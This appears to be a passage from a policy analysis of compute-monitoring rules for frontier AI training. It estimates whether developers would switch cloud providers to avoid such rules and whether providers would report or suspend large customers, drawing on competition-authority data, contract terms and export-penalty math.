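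Lu's most ambitious claim is that forcing providers to write software to break their own encryption would also compel speech. She relies on cases that treat computer code as expression. The FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple unlock a dead gunman's iPhone could have tested the idea, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the court decided the question. Other scholars think code that only performs a function isn't speech. A regulator that only wants to count chips does not need to win this argument.

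A metadata-only design, in which providers report the customer, the chips and the dates but never touch code or data, therefore answers most of Lu's objections. She accepts that regulators who receive less information can do less with it. This hardly affects adding up a customer's use, which requires only the metadata. It matters more when the authority wants to know what the computing was for. In the table of invented customers, the company that runs a finished model has a larger total than the one training a frontier model, and metadata may not be enough to tell them apart. The authority would then have to ask the customer, which is constitutionally easier than making the provider inspect code or data.

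Lu considers the records of one provider at a time, and a combined register might raise another objection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies, partly because together they reveal so much about a person's life. A developer could similarly argue that a complete record of its computing reveals its research plans. This is probably a weak privacy claim for a company, but it is a good reason to treat the register as a collection of trade secrets, letting few people see it and deleting entries early for customers far below the threshold.

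Providers have rights in their own records too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A rule that lets an authority demand extra records from a cloud company should therefore give the company a quick way to challenge the demand. Requiring regular reports in a fixed format is legally safer, since the Court upheld the main reporting duties for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

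## Estimating whether customers would move to avoid the rule

Few frontier developers would change providers just to avoid having to report large training runs, because filing reports costs far less than moving. But some might pay a great deal to escape a rule that could stop a run. The best data on switching come from the UK and describe ordinary businesses, which differ from frontier developers in almost every relevant way. The US chip controls are a closer comparison because they show how customers responded to a restriction, with some Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia.

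### The test

A customer has reason to leave a monitored provider when the burden of being monitored is greater than the cost of switching, and an unmonitored provider has enough capacity to sell. The burden is roughly:

B = c + p × L

Here c is the cost of the paperwork, p is the chance that the provider or the government stops the customer's work, and L is what the customer would lose if that happened. The cost of switching has four parts:

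S = D + E + F + W

D is the charge for transferring data, E is the cost of re-engineering, F is the value of commitments the customer forfeits to its old provider, and W is the cost of waiting for new capacity.

A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations on 32,000 H100s would cost a developer about $138 million at $2 per chip-hour. The other figures in the table are invented, but they show which parts of the estimate matter.

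| Part of the switching cost | Assumption | Leaves at once | Leaves when its contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | 10 petabytes at 5 cents a gigabyte | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Re-engineering | 20 engineers for three months, same type of chip | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Forfeited commitments | 30 days of chips it pays for but doesn't use | $46 million | 0 |
| Waiting | Model arrives a month late, at $50 million a month | $50 million | 0 |
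| **Total** | | **$99 million** | **$3 million** |

Suppose the paperwork costs $1 million and a stopped run would cost the developer $200 million. If the rule only requires reports, the burden is $1 million and the developer stays, both during its contract and when the contract ends. If the rule also creates a 5% chance of a stopped run, the expected burden rises to $11 million. The developer would still finish its contract, but would then leave.

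The same customer can look locked in or able to leave at little cost, depending on how soon its contract expires. If a government announces a strict rule two years ahead, many customers will have time to plan a move they can make cheaply. An enforcer should therefore ask providers when their largest contracts expire, which is probably more useful than asking customers whether they intend to leave.

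The customer may be able to avoid the rule by keeping its existing work with its current provider and placing only its next training run with an unmonitored one. Even in the middle of a contract, this would prevent most of the losses from forfeited commitments.

### How often ordinary customers switch

The CMA, the UK competition authority, concluded in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had studied the market and referred it to the CMA in October 2023.

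That summary is cautious, because the CMA's own count was about 0.1%. According to the CMA's *Appendix H*, AWS, Microsoft and Google supplied lists of customers that spent more than $1,000 a year, covering 2020 to 2023, and the CMA matched the names across the lists. It counted a customer as a switcher if its spending with one provider fell by at least 85% in a year and at least 60% of the lost amount reappeared with the other two.

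| Year | Switchers | All customers | Share of customers | Spending that moved | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 36,310 | 0.11% | $0.3 million | 0.008% |
| 2021 | 38 | 42,325 | 0.09% | $0.4 million | 0.009% |
| 2022 | 41 | 47,031 | 0.09% | $9.1 million | 0.13% |

Most customers who switched were small, typically spending $1,000 to $5,000 a year according to the CMA's provisional report, *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025). But 41 customers of that size could have moved at most $205,000, so a few much larger ones must account for nearly all of the $9.1 million moved in 2022. Large customers therefore do sometimes switch, but too rarely to estimate a rate.

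The CMA says its figures are probably too low and that readers should take only the general magnitude from them. The figures leave out customers that moved to or from Oracle, IBM or a specialist AI cloud. They also leave out customers that moved gradually over several years, as a large company normally would, and some whose names differed too much between the lists to match. The CMA counted only complete switches because it couldn't tell a partial switch from an ordinary fall in use.

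That last choice is the most serious limitation for a compute-monitoring rule. OpenAI used to get nearly all its computing power from Microsoft and now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave and others. The CMA's method would have missed this change, because OpenAI did not cut its use of Microsoft by 85% and the new providers were not in the data. A customer whose needs quadruple in a year can send most of its new work elsewhere without spending less with its old provider. An enforcer would learn more from the share of new capacity that customers place with unmonitored providers.

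### Why they stay

Customers gave the CMA two kinds of reason for staying with their cloud provider. The first was that switching is difficult, because their staff know one provider's tools and their applications rely on features that work differently elsewhere. One customer expected a switch to take 12 months and occupy about 1,000 employees, and others compared it to moving house. The second was that they would gain little by switching, because the three big providers offered similar products at similar prices and quickly copied each other's improvements.

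These reasons have opposite implications for a new rule. If customers stay because moving is expensive, they will probably also put up with some monitoring, but if they stay because the alternatives are no better, monitoring would give them a reason to leave. A low switching rate shows only that the gain from switching has been smaller than the cost, and both could be small. Microsoft made a similar argument to the CMA, saying that customers were generally satisfied and would switch if they had a reason to. The CMA was right to be sceptical of this as a defence of the market, given how profitable the two leading clouds are, but it is a serious warning for anyone who wants to add a new burden.

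Both investigations focused most on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study* (2023) found that the three big providers charged 5 to 10 times as much for egress as some smaller rivals, such as Oracle and OVHcloud. In its customer research, 78% of respondents wanted the fees reduced or removed.

Spending on the fees is a poor guide to how much they deter customers, because a customer deterred by a fee never pays it. The CMA's *Appendix M* therefore multiplied the data each UK customer stored by the list price of moving it all once, then divided the result by the customer's annual spending. On average, the fee was no more than 5% of annual spending if spread over a three-year contract, and up to 5 to 10% if paid in a single year. Discounts would lower these percentages for the largest customers. But the percentages are higher for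 data-intensive work, because the calculation divides by all of a customer's cloud spending, including spending on work that involves little data.

The CMA found that computing on AI chips is not a substitute for ordinary cloud computing, and that the few customers who use AI chips are mainly developers of AI models. It did not claim that its findings on ordinary customers also apply to AI developers.

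### What it costs a frontier developer to move data

Moving 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes, costs $500,000 at 5 cents a gigabyte, which is a realistic list price. For years AWS has charged 9 cents a gigabyte in its main US regions for the first 10 terabytes a month, with the rate falling in steps to 5 cents above 150 terabytes. At those rates the total is about $504,000. A customer of this size would probably pay less, since Microsoft tells customers on its website to ask for a quote if they are moving more than 500 terabytes.

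The fee is about 0.4% of the cost of a $138 million training run. A run three times as large would cost more than $400 million but would not necessarily use three times as much data, so the percentage would probably be even lower. Oracle told the CMA that percentages hide the "sticker shock" of a $10 million bill, but a bill of that size would presumably not shock a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one run.

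Frontier training does far more computation per byte of data than ordinary cloud use. A retailer with years of transaction records and a few small servers may face a fee for moving its data that is large relative to its cloud bill. For an AI developer, that fee is small relative to the bill, and the developer can often keep a second copy of its training data elsewhere.

Moving an unfinished model is cheaper still. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 terabytes, including the running averages that the training software needs to continue, and moving it costs roughly $1,400 at list price. Time isn't much of an obstacle either. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, 16 terabytes takes about 20 minutes and 10 petabytes takes a little over nine days.

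### Software written for one kind of chip

A developer that rents Nvidia chips from one provider can rent the same chips from dozens of others. It runs its own software on them, often with Kubernetes, an open-source program that distributes work across machines. Ofcom thought customers that used basic infrastructure and open-source tools could switch relatively easily, and a frontier developer fits that description better than most banks do. Customers of specialist AI clouds fit it best, since many of these clouds rent out machines with hardly any software of their own. Market researchers working for the CMA found a few companies that automatically sent machine-learning work to whichever cloud had space at a good price.

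The CMA warned that developers often run Kubernetes inside a provider's own management system, and that the surrounding tools may tie them to that provider even though Kubernetes itself is open-source. Such ties make switching harder, but an experienced team can plan around them.

Changing to another type of chip, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, is much harder. Engineers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and other software translates it into instructions for the chip. Nvidia's software for this is CUDA, Google's is XLA and Amazon's is Neuron. Most of the model may run on a new chip after modest changes, but it will probably run slowly until the engineers have done three things:

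- They rewrite the most heavily used routines, called kernels, to suit the new chip's memory and arithmetic units.
- They divide the model among the chips differently. Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 chips very closely, for example, while Google arranges thousands of TPUs in a grid.
- They check that training still behaves properly, because small differences in rounding can build up over weeks.

The extra computing time costs more than the engineers' salaries. Suppose the new chips have the same peak speed and price as H100s, but a rushed conversion achieves 30% utilisation instead of 40%. The run then takes 120 days instead of 90, and the extra month costs $46 million, more than ninety times the fee for moving 10 petabytes.

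A provider's own chips therefore make it harder for a customer to leave than egress fees do. Trainium is available only through AWS, so a developer whose software depends on it can't take that software to an unmonitored provider. A customer that uses Nvidia chips can move to far more providers. To estimate which customers might leave, an enforcer should start by asking what chips they use.

AI coding agents may make switching easier. The CMA expects them to reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree" (*Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). Agents are well suited to rewriting kernels because they can measure the speed of each attempt and compare its output with the original's. Checking whether a month-long run will stay stable on new chips is harder to automate, since a full test costs nearly as much as the run.

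### Finding enough chips

A developer whose software is perfectly portable still needs another provider with enough capacity. The CMA's provisional report described a global shortage of AI chips and quoted a cloud provider's view that very few companies could supply training on the necessary scale. Developers could rent at on-demand rates, but they usually signed one- to three-year supply agreements at lower prices, which meant that much of the existing capacity was already taken.

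That evidence dates from 2024. The world's computing power has grown enormously since then, but demand has grown too. Google, one of the largest owners of AI chips, started renting capacity from SpaceX in October 2026, which suggests it had little to spare. However, Anthropic's deal for all of Colossus 1 shows that a very large block of capacity can come onto the market suddenly when its owner decides to rent it out, and a search limited to companies that already call themselves cloud providers would have missed that block.

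Where customers could move depends on how much capacity is free. The DayOne site in Johor had about 280,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026, enough on paper for eight simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. If tenants had already reserved 95% of it, only 14,000 would be free, less than half of what one such run needs. A developer willing to train for seven months could still use them. Scarcity therefore delays a run more often than it prevents one, and it gives the least protection against developers who can wait.

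### Developers that already use several clouds

Few ordinary customers use several clouds, but many big spenders do. The CMA found that 7.5% of customers used several in 2023 and that they accounted for 38% of spending. It counted anyone who spent more than $1,000 a year on a second cloud, so the figures are weak evidence of how easily these customers could shift their main work. The figures also include a rough allowance for customers of smaller providers. The CMA assumed that half of them used several clouds because, according to its *Appendix I*, customers often treat those providers as secondary suppliers.

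Frontier developers have gone much further in using different types of chips. Anthropic says it runs its Claude models on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium. This is the strongest public evidence that a developer can overcome the differences between chips, because each of the three needs its own kernels and its own way of dividing the model.

In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse that summer. One came from a wrong setting on its TPU servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another involved a hidden error in the software that translates programs for TPUs. Anthropic took weeks to disentangle the faults, partly because they affected its hardware platforms differently. These faults occurred in running finished models. Moving a frontier training run to a different type of chip partway through would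 probably be riskier, and there seems to be no public example of a developer doing it.

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when the two companies changed their agreement to let OpenAI use others. Within a year, OpenAI had signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and AWS. Most of the capacity it added in 2025 used Nvidia chips, so this shows how quickly a developer can spread across providers when it doesn't have to change chips. It also suggests that the contract with Microsoft had limited OpenAI's choice of providers more than the technology had.

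Both companies had years to prepare, and they had money and engineering help from the providers. A smaller developer could not quickly copy Anthropic's approach. More importantly, the main providers of OpenAI and Anthropic are all American companies, so a single US rule could cover them all. Moving work from Amazon to Google would not avoid a rule that applies to both, but it would help if the rule named only some providers or let each one decide how strictly to treat its customers.

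### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

From October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 it did not clearly restrict renting them in third countries. Chinese demand for computing power in Southeast Asia grew during that time. The Carnegie Endowment judges that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models mainly there. This is the most important evidence because it concerns leading developers.

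The best-documented smaller case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into the company. INF Tech obtained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in 32 GB200 racks, at a Jakarta data centre. The Journal identified the operator as Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. The US government would not have allowed the chips to be sold to China, but INF Tech was not on the Entity List, and renting them in Indonesia appeared to be legal.

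Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the 32 racks are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s. At 40% utilisation they would perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and take about 16 months to reach 10²⁶, so a safety rule with that threshold would probably not have covered INF Tech's rental. But the racks have roughly seven times the capacity that triggers a licence requirement under the November 2026 export rule, so the rental would need a licence today.

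The case shows that a customer can find substantial capacity outside the well-known clouds, from a company whose main business is mobile phones. Journalists revealed the deal, as they did Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud.

The INF Tech case does not show that developers move to avoid monitoring. INF Tech could not legally buy these chips for use in China, so staying there meant doing without them. In the test's terms, the chance of being stopped was close to 100%. A company facing a reporting duty, by contrast, can carry on as before once it has filed the report. The case also doesn't seem to involve switching, since there is no sign that INF Tech left a monitored provider to go to Jakarta.

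Total capacity in the region is better evidence than one start-up, but it has also grown for reasons other than the chip controls. Singapore stopped approving most new data centres between 2019 and 2022, which pushed developers into neighbouring Johor. Land and electricity are cheaper there, and demand from local companies is growing. The increase in capacity is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the chip controls, and the true effect could be far smaller.

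Investors expect the growth to continue. Indosat's Qatari parent, Ooredoo, announced a multi-billion-dollar computing business with Nvidia and Nokia in August 2026, according to Fortune's *Qatar Ooredoo Nvidia Nokia unveil multi billion dollar AI compute platform* (2026). The business is aimed at Southeast Asia and will use software to share chips among many customers. The partners say that better use of the available electricity could add up to 40% more computing power, so an enforcer that estimates capacity from the size of a site's power connection may underestimate it.

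Comparing customers from different countries would give a rough idea of how much rental growth came from companies avoiding the chip controls. If Chinese companies' rentals in Malaysia rose sharply after each tightening of the controls while those of Japanese or Indian companies did not, the controls would be the likely cause. Operators must now check who owns their customers, so they have most of the data needed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and until somebody does, claims about how much training the controls displaced should be treated with considerable caution.

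A future safety rule would affect American developers, who have less reason to leave. Their staff, investors and main customers are in the United States. California's and New York's laws apply to the developer, so training a model on chips in Johor would not change its duties. A developer that moved a run abroad just to avoid reporting it would also draw attention to it. A developer would have more reason to move if it expected the government to refuse permission, or if it had few ties to the country that makes the rule.

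### Leaving no unmonitored provider

One proposed solution to displacement is for every country with large data centres to adopt the same rule. No unmonitored provider would then have capacity to sell, so the second condition of the test would fail and low switching costs wouldn't matter.

Nearly every country would have to adopt the rule to stop customers from moving elsewhere. If nine countries out of ten adopt it and the tenth has 50,000 available chips, a developer can still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations there in about two months. The tenth country also gains from staying out, because it attracts customers who want to avoid the rule. A partial agreement still helps because it leaves fewer sites to choose from and makes them easier to watch, but it doesn't reduce avoidance in proportion to the number of countries that sign.

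The US government can avoid much of this problem by controlling the chip supply. The American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips, so the government can attach conditions to the chips, as in the November 2026 rule, without waiting for Malaysia or Indonesia to pass a law. An operator cut off from new chips gradually becomes less useful to anyone who wants to avoid the rule.

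The weakness of supply control is that it works only gradually, because the chips an operator already has will keep working for years. Suppose an operator has 280,000 H100 equivalents, cannot buy more, and lets one customer use all of them. That is 8.75 times as many as it takes to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If frontier runs start at 10²⁶ operations and grow fourfold every year, they will outgrow the site in about a year and a half. But the site can keep producing models at the fixed threshold until the chips wear out. Supply control, like a fixed threshold, therefore does little to stop others from catching up.

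Buying Chinese chips is the other way to avoid the rule. Huawei's site in Horinger has enough computing power for about three runs of 10²⁶ operations at a time, if its software can use the chips as efficiently. The more conditions the United States attaches to its chips, the more reason foreign operators have to buy from Huawei. How many switch will depend on Huawei's output and on the cost of rewriting software, which is high for the same reasons that moving from Nvidia chips to TPUs is expensive. The conditions also have to suit their purpose, and those in the November rule would not reveal an American developer's frontier run.

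### Cheaper switching since 2026

Competition authorities have been trying to make switching easier, which is a problem for enforcement that relies on customers staying with their provider. After discussions with the CMA, AWS and Microsoft gave UK customers better terms in March 2026. Customers that switch pay no egress fees for at least 180 days, even if they move only one service. For customers that use several clouds, both companies cap the charge for transfers between clouds at cost.

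The earlier schemes were much narrower. In 2024 AWS required customers to remove all their data and work within 60 days. Google also allowed 60 days, which it considered long enough (CMA, *Appendix N*). The CMA collected its evidence from customers before such schemes existed (CMA, *Appendix O*), so UK switching rates may have risen since. They probably haven't risen much, because egress fees were only one of several obstacles.

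The EU Data Act goes further and covers every cloud provider with customers in the EU. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025:

- A provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch.
- It must normally complete the move within 30 days, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unworkable.
- Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than the switch costs it. From that date it may charge nothing, including for moving the data out.
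- A customer that uses two clouds side by side can still be charged for transfers, but only at cost.

Providers may still impose penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, as long as they disclose them before the customer signs. The Act therefore doesn't remove the largest contractual item in the worked example. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the switching rules for custom-built services and smaller providers, while keeping the ban on switching charges. A provider hoping to use the relaxed rules would need to check whether the proposal has become law.

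This changes very little for a frontier developer. Removing the egress fee in the example reduces the cost of an immediate move from $99 million to $98.5 million, and the cost of a planned move from $3 million to $2.5 million. The saving is a larger share of the planned move's cost, but it is still trivial compared with the price of the run. Location limits the effect further, because several of Microsoft's terms apply only to UK customers using its UK data centres, and the largest known training sites are in the United States.

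Smaller customers near a low reporting threshold will notice the change more, as will customers that want to divide their work between clouds. Cheap transfers and the direct links that AWS and Microsoft are building between their clouds make it easier to use both. Customers could avoid the rule by dividing their work if one of the clouds is outside it. If both companies must report to the same authority, dividing the work only adds to the effort of matching their records.

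An enforcer can also use the new switching rules to track customers that leave. A customer that wants free switching normally has to notify its provider before leaving, and under the Data Act the notice period may be as long as two months. A compute-monitoring rule could require the provider to file a final report when it receives this notice, listing the number of chips, the dates and, if the customer has named one, the new provider. A customer that moves to another monitored provider should then appear in that provider's records within a few months. If it doesn't, the enforcer can ask where it went.

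## Judging whether a provider would report or suspend a large customer

A cloud provider would probably report a large customer if the law required the same routine report on every customer of that size, and would probably obey a direct government order to suspend one. It is much less likely to suspend a customer worth billions of dollars on its own judgement, because it would certainly lose money by doing so and the government might never find out if it did nothing.

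There seems to be no public example of a provider stopping a frontier developer's training run because a law required it, so the evidence comes from contracts, company accounts, banking and a few suspensions of much smaller customers.

### Volume commitments and take-or-pay contracts

In a volume commitment, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount, or rent a minimum capacity, over a set period. An ordinary company usually commits to a total spend in return for a discount on whatever it buys. For example, a retailer might promise to spend $30 million with a cloud provider over three years and get 10% off. If it has spent only $18 million when the term ends, it owes the other $12 million.

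Contracts for AI capacity are stricter. The customer reserves particular chips for several years, often before the provider has bought them. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. According to CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus, 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts. Customers typically paid 15 to 25% of the contract's value in advance. CoreWeave borrows much of the remaining money it needs, using the contracts as collateral.

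These contracts make it expensive for a customer to switch providers. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, and about 80% of that is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A developer that left Google to avoid a reporting rule would still owe Google the unspent part of its commitment.

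But the provider also depends on the customer, because it has bought chips and borrowed money in the expectation of those payments. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). In the third quarter, it paid $846 million in net interest out of $2.26 billion in adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation (CoreWeave, 2026). If a customer that supplied 30% of its revenue had stopped paying and running costs had stayed the same, CoreWeave would have had about $1.2 billion left for the quarter, barely enough for the interest and some loan repayments.

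### How much providers depend on their largest customers

The amounts in this table are commitments, not money already paid. The last column is a rough guide to how much each customer matters to the provider.

| Customer and provider | Commitment | Period | Weight for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Oracle | More than $300 billion | About five years | Up to 57% of backlog in November 2025 |
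| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | Not published | 45% of commercial backlog at the end of 2025; 11% of sales in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI, Amazon | $138 billion | About eight years | About 13% of AWS's 2025 revenue |
| OpenAI, CoreWeave | At least $22.4 billion | Several years | At most 17% of backlog in September 2026, leaving out newer deals |
| Anthropic, Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | About 12% of Google Cloud's current revenue |
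| Anthropic, Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | About 9% of AWS's 2025 revenue |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | About 1% of Microsoft's current sales |

The Anthropic amounts come from the draft prospectus that CNA describes. OpenAI and its providers announced the Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave deals in 2025 and early 2026. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) gives the Azure commitment and the 11% share of sales, and The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* gives the 45%. Where no provider has published a share, the share in the table is the average yearly commitment divided by the provider's revenue. Actual payments will probably start low and rise over the term, and the provider's revenue will probably rise too.

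Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the provider hasn't yet earned. It exaggerates dependence on customers with long contracts, because ordinary customers may renew every year but never account for much of it. Microsoft's 45% and 11% figures describe the same customer. The 11% is a better measure of what Microsoft would lose next quarter, while the 45% is a better measure of what it has told investors to expect.

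Microsoft received about $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, including a revenue share whose size is unpublished. At a 20% margin, that would be $2 billion of profit, compared with Microsoft's total net profit of $36.6 billion. Microsoft could afford to lose this, although its share price would fall. Such a loss would be much harder for Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft alone supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. CoreWeave has since added other large customers, but it doesn't seem to have published how much of its revenue each now supplies.

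Developers depend on their providers too. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales to customers in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Either company could therefore do Anthropic a great deal of harm by suspending it, but doing so would also reduce the provider's own sales commissions.

A long suspension could leave a developer unable to pay any of its suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once its suppliers deliver the capacity, compared with annualized revenue of about $46 billion in mid-2026. Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly to meet these commitments, so a provider that stopped Anthropic's next model might endanger years of payments to itself and to other providers.

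Contracts that are easy to cancel can also discourage a provider from reporting or suspending a customer. Anthropic can end most of its agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI therefore has a strong reason to avoid annoying Anthropic, even though it has large AI operations of its own.

### What the contracts allow

Providers' standard terms give them broad power to suspend customers. The AWS Customer Agreement lets Amazon suspend an account immediately upon notice if the customer's use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability, or if the customer breaks the agreement. Amazon can also end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or a government request, or for any reason with 30 days' notice.

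Google Cloud's terms normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy before Google suspends it. Google can suspend the customer immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires it, and can terminate if continuing the service would be illegal. So neither company would need to change its ordinary terms to obey an order under a compute-monitoring rule.

A developer that signs a $100 billion contract will almost certainly have negotiated its terms. The parties don't publish these in full, and the summaries leave out how the terms treat a suspension. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft is non-cancellable except for a material breach that Microsoft fails to correct. Suspending Anthropic on a government order would probably not be a breach, but suspending it on a suspicion that turned out to be wrong might be, and Microsoft could then lose the remaining payments.

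It is also unclear whether a customer still owes its full minimum payment during a suspension. The AWS terms make a suspended customer responsible for the charges it incurs while suspended, which covers data still in storage, but they don't make clear whether chips the customer can't use count towards a separate spending commitment. CoreWeave says its backlog depends on meeting "delivery and availability of service requirements", so it may not be entitled to all of that revenue if it withholds the service.

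Where a contract is silent, the result will probably depend on who caused the suspension:

- If the customer broke the law or the contract, the provider has a good argument that the minimum payment continues.
- If a new law prevents the provider from supplying the service to a customer that did nothing wrong, courts may excuse both sides.
- If the provider suspended the customer by mistake, the customer will refuse to pay and may claim damages.

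An American case, *International Minerals & Chemical Corp. v. Llano* (1985), supports the second of these. A mining company had signed a "take-or-pay" contract, promising to pay for a minimum amount of natural gas whether or not it used it. New air-pollution rules then led the company to change its process and use less gas. An appeals court excused it from paying for the gas it no longer took, partly because of the contract's wording. Cloud contracts may be worded differently, but a provider can't assume that a take-or-pay clause will protect its income from a government order.

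Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty fairly easily. A rule could state that a customer suspended for its own violation still owes the minimum payment in its contract, and could protect a provider from damages if it suspends a customer on a written order. US law already protects banks from lawsuits over their reports of suspicious transactions. Without similar protection, a provider's lawyers would have good reason to advise waiting.

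### Conditions for enforcement through intermediaries

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the standard theory of gatekeepers in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent misconduct by withholding its cooperation, as when an accountant refuses to approve false accounts. Kraakman distinguished this from whistleblowing, in which the private party tells the authorities. A compute-monitoring rule may require a provider both to suspend customers and to report them, but a provider may be willing to report a customer it would never suspend.

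Kraakman thought that making gatekeepers liable works under four conditions:

1. Ordinary penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter serious misconduct.
2. The gatekeeper lacks enough private incentive to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

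The second condition clearly holds, since a provider earns money from large training runs while the public bears most of the risk. The first is harder to judge. A large US developer has offices, staff and assets that a government can reach directly, so fining the developer may work well enough. Enforcement through providers is more useful when the developer is abroad, hides its identity or would rather pay the fine than stop.

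Cloud providers meet the fourth condition well if their duty is to count chips, but badly if it is to judge what a model can do. The third condition is the most doubtful when the customer is large, because the provider can act but may not want to.

Even a professional gatekeeper with many clients may be unwilling to lose one that matters to a particular office or employee. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, but still approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. Enron was a very important client of Andersen's Houston office and of the partner in charge of the audit. A regulator that looked only at Microsoft's 11% could miss the same kind of dependence within the company. The people who decide whether to report a customer should not work for the team that sells to it or have bonuses that depend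 on that team.

### The incentive test

A provider that cares only about money will act against a customer if:

d × F > M

A provider does better financially by reporting or suspending a customer if the penalty for failing to act, multiplied by the chance that the government detects the failure, exceeds the profit it would lose by acting. Suppose the customer has a $10 billion contract and the provider makes a 20% margin, so acting would lose it $2 billion in profit. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must exceed $10 billion.

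Few penalties of any kind have been that large. The maximum civil penalty for a US export violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The limit is unchanged in 2026 because the government made no inflation adjustment this year, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*. At $374,474 per violation, it would take about 26,700 violations to reach $10 billion.

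The multiple matters far more, and its effect depends on what counts as the transaction. The November 2026 export rule regulates the hardware, so BIS might use the chips' value instead of the rental contract's. The chip values below are invented.

| What BIS counts as the transaction | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 20% detection | More than the $2 billion at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole $10 billion contract | $20 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
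| $5 billion of chips | $10 billion | $2 billion | Exactly equal |
| $500 million of chips that changed use | $1 billion | $200 million | No |
| Nothing that BIS can value, one violation | $374,474 | About $75,000 | No |

If the fine is based on the whole contract's value, the contract's size doesn't affect the decision. With a fine of k times that value and a margin of m, the provider should act when the chance of detection, d, is greater than m ÷ k. At a 20% margin and a fine of twice the value, that threshold is 10%. The *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would raise the multiple to four, lowering the threshold to 5%, and raise the flat amount to $1.2 million. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that David Peters, the head of BIS's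 export enforcement, has called the current limits insufficient.

BIS sometimes imposes the maximum penalty. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, $252.5 million over about $126 million of illegal shipments to a Chinese chipmaker, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. That was BIS's second-largest penalty of its kind, but it's one-fortieth of the $10 billion in the example. The shipments had ended in July 2022, so the company had the money for more than three years before the fine.

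Nobody knows the chance of detection. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that in fiscal 2025 BIS carried out 1,840 checks on the users of exported goods in 73 countries and completed 53 administrative cases, with $108 million in civil penalties. One case, against the software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million, and the other 52 averaged about $250,000 each. An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, but needs the operator's records to see who used them in the past.

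The $2 billion at stake is also open to challenge. A provider that has already bought the chips still has to pay for them when they are idle, so it loses much more than its margin. If it can rent them to somebody else, it loses much less. CoreWeave's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were 62% of revenue, which roughly indicates how much of each dollar goes towards chips, debt and profit. Applied to a five-year, $10 billion contract, this gives a wide range:

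| Assumption | Loss from acting | Penalty needed at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Provider loses only a 20% margin | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Chips stay idle for all five years | $6.2 billion | $31 billion |
| New customer takes the chips after three months at the same price | $310 million | $1.55 billion |

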